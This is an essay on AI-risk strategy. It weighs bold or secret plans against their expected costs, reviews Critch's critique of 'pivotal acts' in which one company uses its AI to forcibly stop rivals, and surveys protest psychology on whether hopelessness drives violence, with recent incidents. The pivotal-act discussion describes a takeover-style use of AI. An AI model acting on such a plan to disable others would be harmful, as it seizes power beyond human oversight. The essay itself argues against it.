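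These figures assume that a typical project achieves nothing, but Yudkowsky expects most desperate plans against AI to do harm. If such plans lower the chance of survival by one percentage point on average, a plan that seems to raise it by three points gets a corrected estimate of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.2 points, so it probably isn't worth trying.

A defender of bold plans can reply that the true effects of such plans also vary more. If both the true effects and the errors are four times as spread out, r stays the same and bold plans deserve no extra discount. This is a fair point, and nobody knows either spread. The discount should also apply to ordinary AI safety research when donors compare it with something well understood. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raised this worry about comparing safety research with giving cash to poor people.

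People with plenty of data also overestimate the benefits of the plans they choose. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani and Bastani, 2026) examined 55 papers from a leading management journal that used data to choose policies. All but two measured the benefits in a way that exaggerates them. A small group planning in secret to stop an AI company is unlikely to estimate the benefits of its plan more accurately.

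A field that thinks its odds are poor is likely to consider many plans. If 20 groups each look at ten harmful plans and have a 5% chance of wrongly approving each one, somebody will almost certainly approve one, if the mistakes are independent. Groups should therefore ask people who dislike a plan to estimate its effects, and use that estimate instead of their own if they can't explain why the two differ.

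### If others depend on the same trust

A plan can also do harm before anyone carries it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the researcher Andrew Critch makes this argument about pivotal acts, in which one group uses its own AI to stop every rival. He reports having met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted a careful AI company to shut down the others by force.

Critch thinks a company with such a plan would have trouble working with anyone else. It would have to hire people who are comfortable treating the rest of the world as an opponent, and they would soon start to distrust each other too. Rivals would hear about the plan from former employees and might fear for their own safety, which would give them more reason to race and take risks. If the company did build a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

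Critch accepts that AGI could kill everyone and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world allows it. But he denies that the first careful company has to prevent this by itself. Long before it has AGI, he argues, the company will probably have smaller but surprising systems. It can show these to influential people who doubted the danger, and those people could help bring in rules. Critch wants humanity to have ways of disabling dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to use them.

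Several readers thought this missed the point. People who favour pivotal acts usually do so because they expect governments not to listen, and one commenter complained that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch conceded that a process involving many people and institutions is harder to coordinate, but thought it might be more practical and would require less extreme risks. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* mocks people who think they might build a machine that takes over the world but consider it delusional to try to coordinate with others.

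Events have somewhat supported Critch's side of the argument. MIRI, where the idea of the pivotal act comes from, turned to policy partly because officials were taking the danger more seriously than it had expected. That makes it harder to justify a plan on the grounds that nobody will ever listen, though it doesn't show that officials will act in time.

Critch's argument is about one company's reputation, but people who warn about AI also share a reputation. Suppose ten organisations advise the same officials, and the trust they have built together adds two percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. One of them considers secretly paying for fake citizens' groups to demand a ban. The scheme has a 60% chance of staying secret, in which case it would add half a point. If it came out, officials would trust all ten organisations half as much, which would lower the chance of survival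 by one point. On average the scheme gains 0.3 points and loses 0.4, so it does harm. But if the organisation counts only its own tenth of the lost trust, it calculates an average loss of 0.04 points and goes ahead.

A pessimist may answer that trust is worthless to people who will soon be dead, so they should use it up now. In her July 2022 essay *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon writes that what people should give up in a crisis depends on how long it will last and how well they know what to do about it. Skipping a night's sleep makes sense if a problem has to be solved within five hours, but not if it will take a year. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what she needs, so she might reasonably work long hours at a job that leaves her too tired to think.

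Salamon thought the most dangerous period for AI might be a couple of years away or more than thirty, and that nobody had an accurate map of how to get through it. She therefore wanted people to maintain what would be useful in many situations, such as the ability to rely on one another's word, integrity under pressure and practice at getting things done in groups.

Timelines have shortened since then, which weakens her first reason. But she relied more on the second, and it is still unclear what will help. Someone who knew that a single deception would save the world next month might have a reason to use up everyone's trust on it. Without that knowledge, they would be sacrificing trust, which would be useful in almost any effort to save the world, for a plan that probably won't work.

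One reader of the essay admitted to being attracted to emergencies because they leave no awkward choices to make. People who think there is no alternative to a drastic plan should check whether they believe this partly because it is a relief.

### Bold plans that pass

A bold plan can survive all these objections if it meets four conditions. If it fails, most of humanity's other chances must remain intact. The people it affects, or institutions that answer to them, must be able to refuse it. It should still look worthwhile after critics have lowered the estimate of its benefits, and its supporters should be able to announce it openly without losing anyone's trust.

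One candidate is for governments to build the means to halt advanced AI before they decide whether to use them. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls this "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that people who rule it out are in effect planning to die in any future where survival requires slowing down. MIRI calls its version an off switch, and its *Summary* of its proposals describes a short pause that would give countries time to arrange a longer one, during which many uses of AI, including some medical research, would probably continue.

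This plan is very ambitious because it requires rival governments to cooperate against the wishes of some of the world's richest companies. It is also lawful, and governments could undo much of it by letting the companies start again. Suppose that failure would destroy only 1% of humanity's remaining chance of survival. To be worth trying, the plan then needs at least a 0.4% chance of securing survival if p is 30%, and 2.9% if p is 75%. At 5%, both a pessimist and the median leader in the February survey should support it, so their disagreement about p matters much less. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* observes that people who expect a race to end in catastrophe are more likely to work on an international slowdown, while others try to make superintelligence go well despite the race. The post adds that the two plans don't conflict.

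In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its dangers. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on rules for continuing. If the scientists' fears had been unfounded, the pause would have delayed their research by less than a year. An AI pause would be larger and much harder to arrange, since the microbiologists didn't have to persuade a hostile government or companies worth trillions of dollars.

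People can also point out gaps in an open plan and improve it before anyone adopts it, which they can't do if the plan is secret. When supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked Yudkowsky what he thought, he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. As he recounts in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, they later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

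Waiting for certainty is risky too. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how changes in AI and in the world could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. But a hurried or badly designed plan could also be dangerous. If only the most careful country stopped developing AI, a less careful one might take the lead, and whoever controlled the off switch might use it to hold on to power. If these dangers meant that a failed plan would remove 10% of the remaining chance of survival instead of 1%, the median leader should support the plan only if it has at least a 23% chance of securing survival.

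## Whether lost hope leads people to break norms

An attack on an AI company's staff would clearly fail these conditions, but a person who has lost hope might not check them. Psychologists who study protest call a similar worry the "nothing to lose" hypothesis. The hypothesis is that people become more willing to use violence when they stop believing that ordinary politics can help them, since their situation can hardly get worse.

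### Three surveys of people with a grievance

Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, tested the idea on three groups: 332 German students who faced new tuition fees; 156 Muslim students in India, where Muslims are a disadvantaged minority; and 466 British Muslims, whom they asked about British foreign policy in Muslim countries.

The surveys measured efficacy, which in the first two meant the belief that one's group can achieve its aims. German students, for example, said how far they agreed that students "are strong as a group" or had already lost the fight over fees. The British survey instead measured faith in the political system, including whether people felt well represented and trusted the government to do the right thing.

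The German students also said how likely they were to take part in 16 kinds of protest, all of which had already happened in the dispute. These ranged from signing a legal complaint to arson and attacks on police. The other two surveys asked about attitudes to violence by other people. The table gives the correlations with the violent actions:

| Group and type of violence | Correlation with efficacy | Correlation with contempt for opponents or their policies |
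|---|---|---|
| German students, own willingness to be violent | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Indian Muslims, sympathy for violence by Muslim groups | −0.10 | 0.26 |
| British Muslims, support for attacks on Western forces | −0.21 | 0.34 |
| British Muslims, support for attacks on civilians | −0.06 | 0.15 |

People with less faith in their group or in politics were slightly more favourable to violence in every row, but the largest correlation explains only about 4% of the differences between people. When Tausch and colleagues accounted for emotions, a sense of injustice and other differences, low efficacy still predicted violence among the German students and support for attacks on Western forces among the British Muslims. The other two links were too weak to distinguish from chance.

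Contempt was a better predictor in every row. Angry German students were more likely to demonstrate but no more likely to be violent, although angry British Muslims were more supportive of attacks on soldiers. Tausch and colleagues think angry people usually still want to repair relations with their opponents, while contemptuous people have given up on them. If so, a campaigner who despises everyone at an AI company is more worrying than one who is angry with them or only has a high p(doom).

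The German students who believed more strongly in their own power were also somewhat more willing to block university buildings and highways (a correlation of 0.23), so hopeful people can be willing to break rules too.

These surveys can't show how many people would turn violent. The German students' average willingness to be violent was 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 7, so nearly all of them chose the lowest answer and the result depends on the few who didn't. In the Indian survey, every statement about violence included the words "even though I do not condone the violence itself", so a person could agree with all of them and still oppose violence. Tausch and colleagues also acknowledge that cause and effect might run the other way. Someone who already likes the idea of violence may justify it by saying that nothing else works.

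### Whether people think violence works

A student can think peaceful protest is useless without thinking a riot would do any better. In *Predicting Aggressive Collective Action*, Saab, Spears and colleagues therefore measured the two beliefs separately. They surveyed 243 British students in December 2010, days before Parliament voted on higher tuition fees. The students rated how well petitions, marches and walkouts would work, and how well breaking into party offices or throwing eggs at politicians would work. Saab and colleagues also analysed a 2002 poll in which 533 Palestinians gave their views on suicide bombings of Israeli civilians.

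In both groups, people were more supportive of aggression if they thought it worked, and among the students this belief was by far the strongest predictor. Faith in peaceful action made a difference only among people who thought aggression was ineffective. Among them, having one standard deviation less faith in peaceful action went with about 0.10 standard deviations more support for aggression in the students and 0.17 in the Palestinians. The students' willingness to take part themselves showed a similar pattern, but this could have been due to chance.

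Different supporters of violence may therefore need to hear different things. Yudkowsky's argument that attacks on AI companies wouldn't prevent extinction could persuade someone who thinks they would. It may have little effect on someone who doubts that anything works and wants to lash out anyway. Evidence that lawful action can succeed would help that person more.

*‘Nothing to lose or a world to win’* (Uysal, Drury and Acar, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the "nothing to lose" hypothesis. It analysed surveys of 3,833 people in Germany, Turkey and Scotland to study confrontational protest, from demonstrating without a permit to throwing rocks at police. People favoured such protest mainly when they thought it was effective and that violence could be legitimate. Low trust in politicians did not directly predict support for it in any of the three countries. In Scotland, people who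 had more faith in peaceful protest were, if anything, more willing to be confrontational.

This is good evidence against the idea that confrontational protesters are mostly desperate, but weaker evidence about violence. Nearly nine in ten of the participants came from the German survey, where the only confrontational act was joining an unauthorised demonstration. That survey also measured whether people thought such demonstrations were effective by asking whether they would use them to gain influence, so it is unsurprising that people who said yes were more likely to have joined one.

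Uysal and colleagues also adjusted for how legitimate people considered violence, which could hide part of the effect of lost hope. If a man joins a riot because losing faith in politics convinced him that violence is legitimate, his loss of faith contributed. In Scotland, people who trusted politicians less considered protest violence more legitimate. Among the 114 Kurds in the Turkish survey, those with less faith in peaceful protest were more willing to be confrontational (a correlation of −0.28), but this link disappeared after the adjustments.

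*From who we are to what we are willing to do* (Lucarini, Cocco and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 587 people in Chile, may help reconcile these findings. People who thought their group was powerful were more willing to break social norms in protest, while those who thought ordinary protest was effective were less willing. So a movement may be most likely to break norms when its members believe they are powerful but think that marches and petitions don't work.

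Despair seems to make people less inclined to break norms. *The effects of emotions*, another Chilean study, found that people who felt resigned about police repression were less inclined to break norms, while people who felt hostile about it were more inclined to. We would expect Beth to be less inclined too, because she would think violence as useless as anything else she could do.

### What happens after a defeat

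AI risk workers have already lost some political fights and will probably lose more, so it matters how protesters react to defeat. *Failure Leads Protest Movements to Support More Radical Tactics* (Louis, Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues, 2021) combined nine experiments with 1,663 participants. Despite its title, the paper found that a single failure produced partly contradictory reactions.

Louis and colleagues then used computer simulations to study how repeated failure might affect protesters. The simulated protesters reached tipping points at which they became more radical and less attached to democracy. In PsyPost's *New research sheds light on the divergent responses of protesters*, Louis said that support for democracy was high overall but began to erode when the authorities consistently ignored conventional protest. *From Mobilisation to Radicalisation* (Thomas, Ye and colleagues, 2024)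 describes another simulation, in which supporters of a movement stopped taking action but stayed committed to radicalism when the authorities repeatedly and undeniably failed the movement.

Simulated protesters follow rules that researchers wrote, so these models can show how a movement might change but not how often such changes happen. If the models are roughly right, organisers could be wrong to assume that people who stop coming have lost interest. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 volunteers in a campaign for an AI treaty stop coming after its fifth defeat. The organisers would mostly notice the lower attendance, but if three of the 300 later turned to sabotage, they could do much more damage than the loss of volunteers did.

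None of these studies involved people who expected human extinction, and most measured attitudes rather than actions. The few known cases related to AI involve actions or threats, but they are hard to interpret for other reasons.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old man from Texas of the attack. They also allege that he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). They say he had written about his opposition to AI companies and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

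He has pleaded not guilty to federal and local charges, including attempted murder. After a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which treatment replaces ordinary prosecution, but the defence was not asking for this at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

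Police have also considered whether he had help. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence that he had help, and she may have had nothing to do with the attack.

ABC7 San Francisco does not describe the accused man as having any role in AI safety. The prosecutors' account suggests that he acted from ideology, and his lawyer's account suggests that he was ill. Both could be true, since someone losing touch with reality may build his fears around something he has read. But neither is evidence that he had lost hope, and the allegations reported in July don't show whether he thought laws or protests could still stop AI.

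### Two members of Stop AI

Stop AI is a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. In November 2025 it announced that one of its founders had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. The group said he had also renounced non-violence, and that the member he assaulted feared he might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies. Stop AI expelled him and told the police. *Wired* reported that OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a threat from someone formerly associated with the group.

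Unlike the man accused of attacking Altman's home, he clearly worked on AI risk, since he had helped to found and run a group that tried to prevent a catastrophe. His case also fits the "nothing to lose" hypothesis better, because a person who renounces non-violence has presumably lost faith in it. But the group also described him as volatile and erratic, and the assault arose from a quarrel about money. In its statement, the group didn't say how likely he thought doom was or whether he still believed that people could prevent it. Its account may also be incomplete because it had just expelled him.

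Wynd Kaufmyn, another Stop AI protester, went to jail in August 2026 for taking part in a non-violent blockade. Like the founder, Kaufmyn counts as an AI risk worker, but the blockade is evidence of hope, because protesters who openly block a door and accept the punishment usually expect the public, a jury or the company's own staff to pay attention. They are more like the German students who believed in their own power and were willing to block a highway.

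People may disagree about whether such blockades are wise, since one might annoy the officials whom other groups are trying to persuade and damage the trust that all the groups depend on. But a blockade harms few people, and anyone can see who did it and why. The company can call the police, and the protesters can stop if they turn out to be wrong. It would therefore be a mistake to treat Kaufmyn and the man accused of the firebombing as examples of the same trend.

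Three cases are also far too few to show that hopelessness leads to violence. One man may have been psychotic, another was reportedly erratic, and Kaufmyn was peaceful. Hopeless people who do nothing never make the news, so the cases can't show how rare violence is among hopeless people in general.

### How people in the field responded

Stop AI responded to its founder quickly and practically. It kept him from the money, expelled him, warned the police and made its concerns public, although this was bound to embarrass the group. Other groups could do the same. Members of a small campaign are likely to be the first to notice that a friend has begun to talk about weapons, but loyalty or fear of bad publicity may tempt them to keep quiet.

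Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* gave the fullest argument against violence from someone who expects doom. He had to reconcile this argument with his 2023 article for *Time*, which said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and led critics to accuse him of encouraging violence. His colleague Bensinger answered that year that supporting a treaty backed by force does not justify extreme private schemes.

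Bensinger's distinction is familiar. Most people think the police may use force to arrest a drunk driver, but few think this lets a neighbour set fire to his car. A government that enforces a treaty follows published rules, and its citizens can vote it out, while a person with a firebomb acts without asking anyone. Someone can therefore support the treaty and oppose the firebomb without contradicting herself. The treaty may still be a bad idea, since airstrikes could start a war.

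### Whether talk of certain doom invites violence

Critics of AI pessimists argue that if people hear that a few companies will soon kill everyone, some of them will conclude that violence against those companies is self-defence. Even if the speaker condemns violence, an unstable listener may remember only the prediction of doom. Some critics add that anyone who sincerely believed in doom would already be violent, so pessimists who condemn violence must be either insincere or inconsistent.

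A person has a reason to use violence only if it would help, and a high p(doom) doesn't make violence any more likely to help. Expecting a catastrophe also rarely makes people do anything drastic. In the early 1980s, most Americans who thought nuclear war was quite likely didn't even write to their representatives.

The rest of the charge is harder to dismiss, because a few violent people can do great harm. If ten million people heard that AI will certainly kill them, and this raised the share who turn violent from one in five million to two in five million, there would be two more attackers, either of whom might kill someone. No ordinary survey could detect this change. Even at the higher rate, Uysal and colleagues would have had about a 0.15% chance of finding even one such person among their 3,833 participants. So this kind of research can neither prove the critics' charge nor show that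 pessimists' words are harmless.

Pessimists reply that people have a right to know about a danger that could kill them. If Hubinger is right that the risk within a decade is above 10%, silence would leave eight billion people unable to object. Any serious warning might reach someone unstable, but hardly anyone thinks journalists should therefore stop reporting on polluted rivers, wars or corrupt governments.

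This is a convincing defence of warning people, but it doesn't justify every way of warning them. A speaker can say the danger is grave without saying that nothing lawful will help or that everyone at an AI company is a monster. In the protest research, support for violence was linked to contempt and, more weakly, to a loss of faith in ordinary politics, which gives some reason to think these additions are the dangerous part. The evidence comes from other causes and the links are modest, but a speaker usually loses little by leaving out the contempt.

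A speaker who believes that lawful action will fail will find it harder to leave out the hopelessness. Yudkowsky has good reasons for thinking that she shouldn't lie about the odds to keep people calm. She could honestly say that a treaty has a small chance and a firebomb has none. Even this may not persuade a listener who doubts that anything works, like the respondents whom Saab and colleagues found slightly more supportive of aggression. A friend who notices the change in such a listener and gets him to a doctor may do more good than a better argument.

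Contempt can also drive away people who might help. A movement that treated everyone who trains AI models as an enemy would have been less likely to win Coxon over.
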